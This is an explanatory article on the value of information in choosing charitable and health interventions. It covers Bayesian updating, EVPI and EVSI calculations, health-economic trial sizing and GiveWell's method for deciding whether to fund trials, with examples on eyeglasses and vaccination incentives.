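# Value of information and exploration in choosing among causes and interventions

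## The choice between acting and finding out

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Decision analysts developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, largely for businesses, and health economists and charitable funders later adopted it. It can help anyone trying to do good with limited money or labour decide how much to spend on acting and how much on finding out which action is best.

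Suppose a funder has $10 million for health in poor countries. The best programme it knows of hands out mosquito nets against malaria. A newer, untested programme might do far more good than nets, or hardly any good. The funder can put all $10 million into nets today, or it can spend $1 million on a trial of the newer programme and put the other $9 million into whichever programme then looks better.

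A cause is a problem area, such as malaria, that many interventions could address. An intervention is a particular thing one can fund or do, such as distributing nets. Cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar or per hour of work. In global health, the usual unit of good is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a condition that leaves someone deaf for ten years and then kills them five years early. If deafness carries a weight of 33.3%, the loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333), or 8.33 DALYs. Reasonable people can disagree about the weights by enough to double or halve a total, but Ord thinks this hardly matters when interventions often differ a hundredfold in cost-effectiveness.

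Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose nets avert 6 DALYs per $1,000. This is close to the figure that *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, a survey by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, derives from 2022 cost estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the newer programme has a 20% chance of averting 20 DALYs per $1,000 and an 80% chance of averting only 1. Its expected value is (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 1) = 4.8 DALYs per $1,000, so a funder that had to choose today should choose nets, and expect to avert 60,000 DALYs rather than 48,000.

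### Beliefs before and after evidence

The 20% is a prior, a degree of belief held before the new evidence comes in. The belief that the funder should hold afterwards is the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{good}) \times P(\text{good})}{P(\text{result})}$$

Suppose the trial gives a favourable result 90% of the time if the newer programme is good, and 20% of the time if it is poor. The probability of a favourable result is then (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.34, and the posterior probability that the programme is good is 0.18 / 0.34, or about 53%. This gives the newer programme an expected value of about 11 DALYs per $1,000, well above that of nets, so the funder should switch. After an unfavourable result, the posterior falls to about 3%, the expected value falls to about 1.6, and the funder stays with nets.

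Before the trial, the funder cannot expect its belief to move in either direction, because the two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, average to the prior of 20%. The trial helps only because the funder can act differently depending on the result. With these numbers, a funder that pays for the trial expects to avert about 69,500 DALYs with its remaining $9 million, compared with 60,000 if it spends its whole budget on nets immediately.

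All of this depends on a prior that someone supplied by judgement. In the 1950s many statisticians thought such numbers had no place in science. Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, describes in *Decision Analysis* (2002) how he and his colleagues collected them anyway, many from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated readily, but their ranges were too narrow. Intervals that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. A funder whose ranges are also too narrow will tend to underestimate how far a study could change its view, and so buy too little information.

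### Exploration, exploitation and unequal options

To exploit is to use the option that now looks best. To explore is to try or study options in order to learn about them. The philosopher Amanda Askell, in her talk *The Moral Value of Information* (2017), adds a further possibility, to evade: put the money elsewhere, or hold on to it for now. What separates these is the reason for acting, and the same act can serve for more than one. In Askell's example Amy gives $100 to a charity for the good it will do directly. Bella gives $100 to the same charity to find out how much good it does, meaning to give more if the answer is encouraging. (Where such choices repeat many times, mathematicians model them as multi-armed bandits.)

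The value of exploring depends heavily on how much the options differ. If every health programme did roughly as much good per dollar, the funder could pick one at random and lose little. Published estimates vary widely, however. Ord found that 108 interventions from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 compendium, ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. 80,000 Hours calculates that the mean of the same data is 23 and that the top 2.5% of interventions average 250. If these estimates are right, $10 million averts 50,000 DALYs when spent at the median and 2.5 million when spent on the top group. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few values are far larger than the rest and account for much of the total. If a funder backed all of Ord's interventions equally, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit.

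Interventions can also do harm. In a database of about 370 US social policies that 80,000 Hours examined, roughly 70 left people worse off overall.

However, the face-value figures almost certainly overstate the potential gain, because anyone who picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. The 2006 compendium estimated that mosquito nets provided 90 DALYs per $1,000, about fifteen times the figure of 6 used above. 80,000 Hours attributes some of that drop to donors having used up the best opportunities and most of it to error in the original estimate. Overall, it guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions within a cause are actually 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, whereas the raw data suggest 8 to 20 times.

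Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, reached a similar view by simulation. He fitted 93 interventions from the compendium's third edition to a power law, a curve on which the share of interventions above a given level of cost-effectiveness shrinks by a constant factor each time the level rises tenfold. A lognormal curve, which predicts fewer extreme values, also fitted well. On the fitted power law, about one in 13 of the interventions that reach any given level also reach ten times that level. Dickens then added error to simulated data and found that it makes highly cost-effective interventions look more common than they are. If the real estimates are typically off by 100%, the true figure is nearer one in 63.

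A funder that already supports nets can hope to gain only the difference between nets and something better, not the sixty-fold gain open to a funder starting from the median. Error shrinks the likely difference, but it also makes the funder's current ranking less trustworthy, and research could correct that ranking.

### When information has value

Information is worth something to the funder only if it could change the decision, the change would matter, and it arrives in time.

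The first condition is that the result could change the decision. If the newer programme's good case had been 5 DALYs per $1,000 instead of 20, the funder would have chosen nets whatever the trial found, so the trial would have had no value for this decision. The first general lesson in Pannell Discussions, a blog on agricultural and environmental economics, is that information has no value if it cannot change a management choice. It is easy to fail this condition without noticing, because a question can be important and uncertain even when no answer would change what anyone does.

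Now suppose the good case is 6.5 DALYs averted per $1,000, compared with 6 for nets. A perfectly accurate trial could still change the decision, but it would offer only a 20% chance of averting an extra half a DALY with each of 9,000 lots of $1,000. That is an expected gain of 900 DALYs, while spending the trial's $1 million on nets would have averted 6,000. The size of the later spending matters as much as the gap between the options. GiveWell staff make this case for the trials they fund (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025). They direct around $10 million a year to new randomized trials, at a high opportunity cost, and give examples where the results affected tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars in later grants.

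Timing is the condition funders can most easily overlook, because even an excellent study can finish after the decision has been made. A three-year trial can't help someone who must commit the money this year. Even when the decision can wait, people go without nets in the meantime. Askell counts delay as a drawback of gathering information, and points out that nobody should stop to gather data when a car is coming towards them.

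A policy-maker can also gather information too early. Cipriano and Weber (2017), in *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy*, modelled a US programme that would screen people for hepatitis C when they turn 50. Infection is most common among people born around 1956 and falls by about 11% with each later birth year, so at some point screening the next group stops being worthwhile. A survey of infection rates today might cost money without changing current policy. In one of their illustrations, the best plan could be to screen for six more years before measuring infection rates. They found it generally best to delay gathering information until it is likely enough to affect the policy-maker's decision.

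None of this requires much arithmetic. In *What do you need to know to make a decision*, David Manheim, who wrote a dissertation on the quantitative methods, advises almost everyone against using them. He suggests spending five timed minutes on a few questions: what the decision is, what relevant information one lacks, whether having it would change the choice, whether one can get it, and whether it would be worth the cost. That seems right for most personal decisions, but with $10 million at stake, the last question is often hard to answer without calculation.

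### Three ways to learn

The cheapest way to learn is desk research, which includes reading existing studies, checking other people's calculations, modelling costs and effects, and asking those who run programmes. It can overturn a ranking without any new data. The 2006 compendium placed deworming near the top of its list, at 333 DALYs per $1,000. 80,000 Hours recounts that later checks found the estimate full of errors, and by 2022 GiveWell's model put deworming roughly level with nets. However, desk research can only turn up what somebody has already recorded or noticed.

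GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* (2026) describes two studies of very different sizes. One was a large randomized trial in Bauchi, Nigeria, of door-to-door delivery of oral rehydration solution. This is a cheap and effective treatment for dehydration from diarrhoea, but few of the children who need it receive it. Early results indicate that 3,000 community distributors reached about 80% of households with young children and that use of the treatment rose. GiveWell is now considering whether to pay for the model at scale. The other study was a household survey in six Indian cities on how much iron-fortified flour people were eating and who in the household ate it. Its question was much narrower, but GiveWell used the answers directly in its decision to renew the programme's funding.

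A funder can also make a grant partly to see what happens. GiveWell has paid GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households, to pilot three changes to its usual programme: grants to local businesses before the cash arrives, transfers aimed at the poorest young adults, and transfers combined with new footbridges to markets. The money does some good whatever GiveWell learns from it. In *How Do You Value Information?* GiveWell compares this sort of spending to a long trip a couple takes before committing to each other. They would learn more from a road trip with a tent than from a beach resort, even if the resort is nicer. A funder can likewise choose a harder site, or pay for extra measurement, to learn more from a grant.

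Without a comparison group, a pilot grant that happens to coincide with a good harvest will look like a success. A good trial avoids this problem, so funders often start with cheaper methods and move to more expensive ones. GiveWell's work with GiveDirectly began with a smaller scoping grant to look for promising variations.

### Where the method came from

Raiffa did the founding work with Robert Schlaifer, a classical Greek scholar whom Harvard Business School had assigned to teach statistics when its only statistician retired. Schlaifer read the standard authorities and concluded that they were wrong to study inference apart from the decisions it was meant to serve. He and Raiffa published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961, but very few people read it. For their students, Raiffa drew problems as a tree with four steps: choose an experiment, see its result, choose an act, and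 learn the truth. The funder's problem has the same structure. In 1966 Ronald Howard of Stanford, working independently, also named the field decision analysis.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two measures of the value of information. Raiffa and Schlaifer used the expected increase in utility, and Howard later used the buying price, which is the most one should pay for the information. The two measures agree for a risk-neutral decision-maker but can differ for others. In USC Viterbi's *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (2026), the engineer Ali Abbas argues that most organisations still use the wrong one.

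Medicine took up the method next. Cipriano and Weber trace its use there from Milton Weinstein, who proposed using it to set priorities for health research, to Karl Claxton, who applied it to the size of clinical trials and the adoption of new treatments. By 2020 an international task force had issued good-practice guidance, *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, by Fenwick, Steuten, Knies and seven colleagues. The task force started from the premise that under a fixed budget a wrong choice leaves people in worse health, so reducing the chance of one can be worth paying for. Philanthropy came later, and in 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, totalling about $39 million, specifically to inform its future funding.

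In Askell's example, Amy and Bella each give $100 to a charity that works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some funders now think the most likely source of such a catastrophe is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, so researchers cannot use a trial to count the catastrophes a grant averted. If transformative AI arrives soon, even a sound finding may come too late to use.

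## Calculating what information is worth

The choice between nets and the newer programme had two options and two possible trial results, so the arithmetic was short. With more options, and uncertainty that comes in degrees, the calculation keeps the same shape and a spreadsheet can do the work:

1. List the options, including whatever the funder would do if it learned nothing more.
2. Put a probability distribution on the cost-effectiveness of each one.
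3. Find the option with the highest mean. This is the best choice now.
4. Simulate what the funder would learn. Draw a possible truth from the distributions, then draw a result that the study could give if that were the truth.
5. Find the best choice after that result, using Bayes' rule to combine it with the distributions from step 2.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 thousands of times, and average the true value of the options chosen.
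7. Subtract the mean value of the best choice now.

Health economists have separate names for the answer, depending on how much the funder learns in step 4. Write θ for everything uncertain and V(d, θ) for the value of option d if θ is the truth. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning θ exactly:

$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\big[\max_d V(d,\theta)\big] - \max_d E_\theta\big[V(d,\theta)\big]$$

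The expected value of perfect information is the value the funder would expect if it could learn the true value of every option before choosing, minus the value it expects from choosing the option that looks best on average now. This difference is the most that any study can be worth.

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one uncertain quantity, φ, exactly, while everything else stays uncertain. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from seeing the data Z that a particular imperfect study would produce:

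$$\text{EVPPI}_\varphi = E_\varphi\big[\max_d E_{\theta\mid\varphi}V(d,\theta)\big] - \max_d E_\theta\big[V(d,\theta)\big]$$

$$\text{EVSI}_Z = E_Z\big[\max_d E_{\theta\mid Z}V(d,\theta)\big] - \max_d E_\theta\big[V(d,\theta)\big]$$

The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is the EVSI added up over all the people or dollars the decision covers, minus the cost of the study. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) recommend choosing the sample size with the highest ENBS.

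### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on one of two options. Option A is certain to yield 10 units of good per dollar. The funder's beliefs about option B's yield per dollar follow a normal distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 4. Without more information, the funder should choose A, which would yield 100 million units.

Start with perfect information. Each row of the simulation draws a true value for B. If B is 14, the funder picks B and gains 4 units per dollar over A. If B is 7, it stays with A and gains nothing. B beats A in about 40% of rows, by an average of 2.85, so the average gain over all rows is about 1.15 units per dollar. For a normal distribution there is also an exact formula:

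$$\text{gain} = s\,\big[\phi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big], \qquad z = \frac{\text{gap between the means}}{s}$$

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, Φ is the area to the left of z, and s is the standard deviation of the funder's eventual estimate of B. Perfect information would move the estimate to B's true value, so s = 4 and z = 1/4. The formula gives 4 × (0.387 − 0.25 × 0.401), or 1.15 units per dollar. Over $10 million, that is 11.5 million units, as many as $1.15 million spent on A would buy.

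Now suppose the funder can buy a study of B whose error also has a standard deviation of 4. The prior and the study are equally precise, so the new estimate falls halfway between 9 and the study's result. The funder should therefore switch to B only if the result is above 11, and the chance of that is about 36%. The estimate will move less than it would with perfect information:

$$s = \frac{4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}} = 2.83$$

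With z = 1/2.83 = 0.354, the same formula gives 2.83 × (0.375 − 0.354 × 0.362), or 0.70 units per dollar. The EVSI is therefore equivalent to spending $0.70 million on A, about 60% of the ceiling. The rest is lost to mistakes. In about 10% of rows the study leads the funder to switch to B when A is better, and in about 14% the funder stays with A when B is better.

If the study costs $300,000, its ENBS is about $0.40 million. A study with four times as many participants would halve the error and raise the EVSI to $0.98 million, but if it also cost four times as much, $1.2 million, its ENBS would be about -$0.22 million. A quarter-sized study for $75,000 would have an EVSI of $0.32 million and an ENBS of about $0.25 million, so the original study is the best of the three. *Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care* shows the same pattern for a proposed trial, whose cost rises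 linearly with its size while the expected benefit flattens out. The best size for one comparison is 780 patients per arm.

These figures assume the study's cost comes from outside the $10 million. If it comes out of the same budget, the funder has less money left to spend using the finding, and the most it should pay for the study falls from $0.70 million to about $0.65 million.

Some inputs affect the answers much more than others when changed one at a time. In each row below, the study has the same error as before, and values are in millions of dollars spent on A.

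| Case | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Original: B has mean 9, standard deviation 4, budget $10 million | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Budget $1 million | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Budget $100 million | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| Standard deviation of B is 2 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of B is 8 | 2.72 | 2.38 |
| Mean of B is 10 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Mean of B is 7 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Mean of B is 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The EVSI is proportional to the budget, but halving the spread cuts the EVSI by more than nine-tenths, because an imprecise study can then rarely move the estimate past 10. Information is worth most when the means are equal, and for a given gap between them, it is worth the same whichever option is ahead. If B had a mean of 11, the funder would start with B, and the study would still be worth $0.70 million because its result might lead the funder to switch to A.

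Suppose B's value is the sum of independent health and income benefits, with standard deviations of about 3.5 and 2. The EVPPI is 0.94 units per dollar for learning the health benefit exactly and 0.40 for learning the income benefit exactly, so the funder should look first for a study of health. The two figures add up to more than the EVPI of 1.15, so they should not be treated as shares of it.

EVPPI is harder to compute in a large model because the average over φ requires a separate average over everything else for each value of φ. Jackson and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the analyst runs the model once on several thousand random draws and fits a curve of each option's value against φ. The curve's height estimates the option's mean value given φ. The analyst then averages the height of the highest curve across the draws. Fitting the curves against simulated study results instead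 gives the EVSI. The free software package voi does both calculations. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the international task force's advice on which method suits which problem.

### Why free information never lowers expected value

The EVSI is positive in every row of the table. For someone who maximises expected utility, it can be zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, though Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

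Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. Someone who looks first can choose a different act for each result. Someone who doesn't look must choose one act for all of them. So the theorem comes down to this:

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The left side can't be smaller, because the person who looks could always choose the same act whatever the result. The two sides are equal only when a single act is best after every result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government setting taxes. If it can pick the best regime for each state, total income will be at least as high as under the best single regime for the whole country. The guarantee covers only expected value, so a particular result can still mislead.

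Skyrms spells out several assumptions that the proof needs. Getting the information must take no money, time or other resources. It must also not change the situation, as it does in Skyrms's example from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Finally, the decision-maker must be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.

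For a funder, the last of these seems the most doubtful. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that nobody should be certain of updating correctly, and that someone with realistic doubts can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. In the A and B example, suppose a very small study of B has an error with standard deviation 16. Used properly, it is worth almost nothing, because it should barely move the estimate. But a funder that took the result at face value would switch to B whenever it came out above 10, which would happen almost half the time, and would lose about 0.09 units per dollar on average. An organisation that knows its board overreacts to small studies therefore has a reason not to run them. Neth also notes, citing a later paper of Good's, that the argument for free information does not carry over to deciding whether someone else should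 learn more before choosing. This limit applies to funders because they often buy evidence for governments to act on.

Other failures depend on disputed questions in philosophy. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with sixty positions but no markings, and a viewer who can place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, the viewer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer now thinks the number is probably even, when it is odd. The viewer is misled in the same way at every position, so anyone planning to bet on odd or even would do better not to look. Good's proof assumes that the possible pieces of evidence never overlap, but here they do. Philosophers disagree about whether real perception works like the clock.

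Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of performing it would be. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expects you to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Offered a look inside, an evidential decision theorist refuses. Whatever she saw, she would then take both boxes, and that is evidence that the closed one is empty. The theorem can fail as well for people with certain kinds of aversion to risk, or with imprecise probabilities, as Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?*

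For most funding decisions, none of these philosophical cases seems a good reason to refuse a free, competent study, so the practical question is nearly always whether the information is worth its price.

### How health economists choose studies

A health service has to compare health with money, so analysts put both on one scale. If a treatment yields Y units of health and costs C, and the service will pay λ per unit, the treatment's net monetary benefit is λY − C. The unit is usually the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equal to one year in full health, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses a λ of around £20,000 to £30,000. Each treatment's net monetary benefit then replaces V in the formulas.

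*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (Breeze, Pidd and colleagues, 2025) applied the full procedure to SWiM, an online self-help programme that costs about £221 per person and aims to help people who have just finished a weight-loss programme keep the weight off. The only direct evidence was a small six-month feasibility study, in which SWiM users ended up 3.9 kg lighter relative to the comparison group, with a confidence interval that just included zero. In a four-hour workshop, four experts used this study and evidence on similar programmes to produce probability distributions for the effect after one and two years. The researchers then drew 3,000 sets of inputs and, for each, simulated the lifetime health and costs of 50,000 people.

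On average, SWiM was worth its cost in every group of patients, so the best choice without more evidence was to offer it. The probability that it was worth its cost ranged from 65% to 80%. A trial would be valuable mainly because it might show that the NHS should not offer it.

The researchers compared 24 possible trials, which varied in size (500 or 2,000 participants), follow-up (one or two years) and patient group (six groups). The trials would cost between £1.5 million and £2.6 million each. Twelve had a positive expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). The table covers the two-year trial with 2,000 participants, which would cost £2.57 million, for four of the six groups.

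| Participants have just finished | Eligible people per year | EVSI per person | EVSI over ten years | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five weight-loss programmes | 89,742 | £20.47 | £15.8m | +£13.2m |
| The diabetes prevention programme | 53,000 | £29.39 | £13.4m | +£10.8m |
| Behavioural weight management | 18,323 | £20.58 | £3.2m | +£0.7m |
| The diabetes remission programme | 960 | £20.15 | £0.17m | −£2.4m |

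The first and last rows have almost the same value per person, so the difference in ENBS comes from how many people the decision affects. The diabetes prevention group has the highest value per person because SWiM's expected benefit was smallest there, at £164 per person, and a trial is more likely to reverse a decision when the gap between means is narrow. In the behavioural group, a two-year trial with 500 people did very slightly better than one with 2,000.

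Some of these inputs are weakly supported. Four experts is fewer than the guidance suggests, and the model treats SWiM as equally effective whichever programme people had attended. The totals also seem to count ten years of patients from the day the trial starts. Leaving out the first two years, while the trial is still running, would cut the top figure from £15.8 million to about £12.2 million. That is still nearly five times the cost of the trial, so the case for a large trial across all five programmes looks safe, but the case for the behavioural group alone does not.

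The method can also show which questions are not worth researching. *Concomitant health benefits package design and research prioritisation* (Schmitt, Ochalek and colleagues, 2021) examined 21 treatments that Malawi was considering for its package of free health care. The benefits of first-line tuberculosis treatment were very uncertain, but even on pessimistic assumptions it would avert at least 1.1 million DALYs more than the same money spent elsewhere, so research on it would have had no value for this decision. Only eight of the 21 decisions were uncertain, and three accounted for most of the possible gain from research, about 122,000 DALYs. Male circumcision to prevent HIV came first, at about 66,000, even though it was already expected to be one of the best uses of the money.

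Where a full simulation is impractical, Woods, Rothery and colleagues (2018), in *Setting Research Priorities in Global Health*, suggest a rougher method. The analyst first finds the trigger point, which is the value of the quantity under study at which the best choice changes. For each value beyond that point, the analyst multiplies the gain from switching by the probability of that value, then adds up the results. If the trigger point is implausible, the study isn't worth doing. For example, Jackson and colleagues expect a policy that halves pollution from transport to prevent 375 strokes a year, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800, and suppose that it is worth adopting only if it prevents more than 500. On current evidence, the policy isn't worth adopting. Learning that the true number is 700 would be worth 200 strokes a year, while learning that it is 300 would be worth nothing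 because the decision wouldn't change.

Woods and colleagues also warn that research can do good and still be a poor use of money. In their invented example, a study leads to better decisions in two countries and averts 1,025 DALYs after allowing for local costs. If the study costs the funder $1 million, spending the same sum on health care in the country where care is cheapest would avert 5,000. In other cases, research is much better value than spending on care. In *Methods to place a value on additional evidence*, McKenna, Griffin and colleagues (2016) looked back at CRASH, a trial of corticosteroids for head injuries. They estimated that uncertainty about the treatment had been causing 40 deaths and the loss of 1,067 years of full health annually. To match the benefit of the trial, the NHS would have had to spend another £205 million elsewhere.

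### Common errors

Most mistakes happen in the first two steps, before any calculation. For a normal distribution, ranges as narrow as those Raiffa's experts gave imply a standard deviation about 64% as large as it should be. A funder whose ranges were equally narrow would put B's standard deviation at 2.6 instead of 4, and would value the study at about $0.19 million instead of $0.70 million. It would then turn down the study at a price of $300,000, even though the study was worth more than twice that.

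Analysts can also narrow the distributions themselves. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao put distributions on the cost-effectiveness of five GiveWell-recommended charities and calculated that perfect information about all of them would justify spending at most 11.3% of the budget. They admit that when a distribution had very long tails, or a real chance of harm, they assumed they had made an error and "fixed" it. In a field where a few options may be far better than the rest, trimming the tails removes the cases in which information would be most valuable. Their models also leave out the possibility that a model is wrong.

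Leaving out options has a similar effect. Adding a third option, C, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6, to A and B raises the EVPI from 1.15 to about 2.4 units per dollar. C has the lowest mean of the three, so a funder choosing today would ignore it, but it has a fair chance of being the best. Nolan and colleagues found something like this when they made a rough three-day model of a charity that treats and prevents childbirth injuries, which was not on their list. Perfect information about that charity would have justified spending up to 17% of the budget, more than perfect information about all five of the others.

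Another mistake is to treat the EVPI, which is simple to calculate, as the value of a real study. In the A and B example, a $1 million study would cost less than the EVPI but still lose the funder $0.3 million. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review, found no study in its field that had gone on to report an EVSI or ENBS. Nolan and colleagues cite the consultant Douglas Hubbard's rule of thumb, which is to spend about a tenth of the ceiling. That is safer, but a fixed fraction can be badly wrong, since the study of B was worth 60% of its ceiling. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, an analysis of treatments for stroke patients, the EVSI ranges from 19% to 84% of the ceiling depending on sample size. Larger samples also reduce only random error, so they won't fix a study that measures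 the wrong population or measures the right one badly.

Finally, every formula here assumes that the decision-maker will switch when the evidence favours switching. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the study of B is worth $350,000, and at a price of $300,000 it barely breaks even. The SWiM figures count everyone who finishes a weight-loss programme. If one in ten of them took up SWiM, the best trial would be worth about £1.6 million but would cost £2.6 million. Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2015), in *How to estimate the health benefits of additional research*, estimate the benefit of new research separately from the benefit of getting doctors to act on existing findings, which will sometimes be the better purchase. Woods and colleagues point out that published results are free for anyone to use, so a funder that counts only its own grants will instead undervalue a study that several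 governments would act on.

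## Deciding whether to pay for a study: GiveWell's method and results

When GiveWell considers funding a trial, it uses a much shorter calculation than the one behind the SWiM study. The calculation has about half a dozen inputs, most of them staff judgements, and fits on one slide. In *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*, Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) treat it as one factor in the decision, and Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* gives a worked example.

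GiveWell expresses cost-effectiveness as a multiple of that of GiveDirectly's cash transfers. A programme at "10 times cash" does ten times as much good per dollar as those transfers. GiveWell's minimum for grants, which it calls its bar, is typically 10 times cash.

### A $2 million trial

In Brown's example, a trial costs $2 million. GiveWell thinks there is a 30% chance that the result will persuade it to move $10 million a year for ten years into the programme being tested. If so, the programme would be worth 11 times cash, and the money would otherwise have gone to something worth 10 times cash.

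1. Each dollar moved gains 11 − 10 = 1 times cash, so moving $10 million a year does as much extra good as handing out another $10 million a year in cash.
2. There is only a 30% chance of this, so the expected gain is $3 million a year.
3. Ten years of $3 million is worth about $24.3 million today at a discount rate of 4%. (The slides don't give a rate, but GiveWell uses 4% elsewhere and it reproduces their total.)
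4. Dividing by the trial's $2 million cost gives about 12 times cash.

The whole calculation is one product:

$$\text{value of the trial} = \frac{p \times F \times A \times (c_1 - c_0)}{C}$$

Here p is the probability of a positive update, F the money moved each year, A the discounted number of years (8.11 for ten years at 4%), c₁ and c₀ the cost-effectiveness of the new and old uses of the money, and C the cost of the trial.

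The same $2 million, spent on ordinary grants at 10 times cash, would do as much good as $20 million in cash. The trial's expected benefit is $4.3 million higher in cash, or only about $430,000 in ordinary grants. The trial breaks even when p is 20 / 81.1, or about 25%, so the case for it depends on GiveWell being able to tell a 30% chance from a 25% one.

| Change to the example | Value of the trial (times cash) | Break-even probability |
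|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 25% |
| The programme proves to be worth 10.5 times cash | 6.1 | 49% |
| The programme proves to be worth 12 times cash | 24.3 | 12% |
| GiveWell moves $5 million a year | 6.1 | 49% |
| The funding lasts five years | 6.7 | 45% |
| The funding starts three years later | 10.8 | 28% |
| The trial costs $3 million | 8.1 | 37% |

Halving the probability, the money moved or the gap between the two programmes halves the trial's estimated value. The gap is the most sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two large estimates. If 11 should have been 10.5, GiveWell's estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness is off by less than 5%, but its estimate of the trial's value is off by a factor of two. Nobody can estimate a charity's cost-effectiveness to within 5%. A delay lowers the trial's value less than one might expect, unless GiveWell has already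 committed the money by the time the results arrive.

### A real case: eyeglasses

Brown's example counts only good news about a programme that GiveWell would not otherwise fund. GiveWell faced a harder case in May 2024, when it recommended a grant of up to $4.8 million, of which it would pay $3.8 million, for a randomized trial of reading glasses for adults with poor near vision in India and Kenya. Two earlier trials suggested that glasses were worth about 15 times cash for workers in rural Bangladesh and 11 times for tea pickers in Assam. However, the grant page, GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine* (2024), gives the middle half of the plausible range as 2 to 41 times cash.

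Bad news from the trial would also be useful, because GiveWell would probably have funded some glasses anyway. In the central case of its spreadsheet, GiveWell assumes a 70% chance of funding glasses without the trial, at $34.4 million a year. If the trial produces an answer, there is a 70% chance that glasses look better than the funding bar and a 30% chance that they look worse. After good news, GiveWell would move money from programmes 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers to glasses at 11 times. After bad news, it would move money from glasses at 9 times to programmes at 10 times. Across all its cases, GiveWell attributes 70% of the trial's value to bad news.

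The average result is 14 times cash. GiveWell subtracts 20% for the risk that the trial's result is misleading and 10% for the chance that someone else would have paid for the trial, then adds 20% for the effect on other funders, which leaves 13 times cash. Rethink Priorities has a separate model for research aimed at other funders.

The spreadsheet seems to apply the same probability twice. GiveWell multiplies $34.4 million by the 70% chance of funding glasses anyway to find how much money bad news would redirect, then multiplies the chance of bad news by the same 70%. It treats good news the same way, using the remaining 30%. Applying each probability once would raise the central result from about 15 times cash to about 29 times.

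The estimates of 11 and 9 also seem inconsistent with GiveWell's other beliefs. The estimates after good and bad news should average to today's estimate, but they average to (0.7 × 11) + (0.3 × 9) = 10.4, while the spreadsheet elsewhere puts glasses at 13. Some of this gap may be deliberate caution, because the earlier trials covered jobs in which sharp near vision matters most. But if glasses could easily be worth only 2 times cash, the estimate after bad news should on average be much lower than 9. Both problems make the trial look less valuable than GiveWell's own beliefs imply, so its decision to fund the trial looks safe.

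### What the studies changed

The largest success is New Incentives, a charity that pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums when they bring children for routine vaccinations. According to Brown, GiveWell granted $4 million for a trial across 167 clinics. Uptake rose by 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the vaccine, and the effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess. More than $100 million in grants followed. GiveWell also provided up to $1.9 million to keep the charity running through the rest of the trial and while GiveWell evaluated the results (GiveWell 2020).

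The trial's value depends on what the $100 million would otherwise have achieved. At the time, GiveWell put New Incentives at about 11 times cash. If the alternative was 10 times cash, the gain was equivalent to $100 million in cash, or 25 times cash for each dollar spent on the trial, before discounting. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) later raised the estimate for the three original states to about 22 times cash, which would make the trial worth about 300 times cash. Most of the increase came from a fall in the cost per child from about $39 to $18, which the trial had not measured. GiveWell attributes the fall to economies of scale, the charity's own savings and a weaker Nigerian currency, but hasn't investigated the causes in depth.

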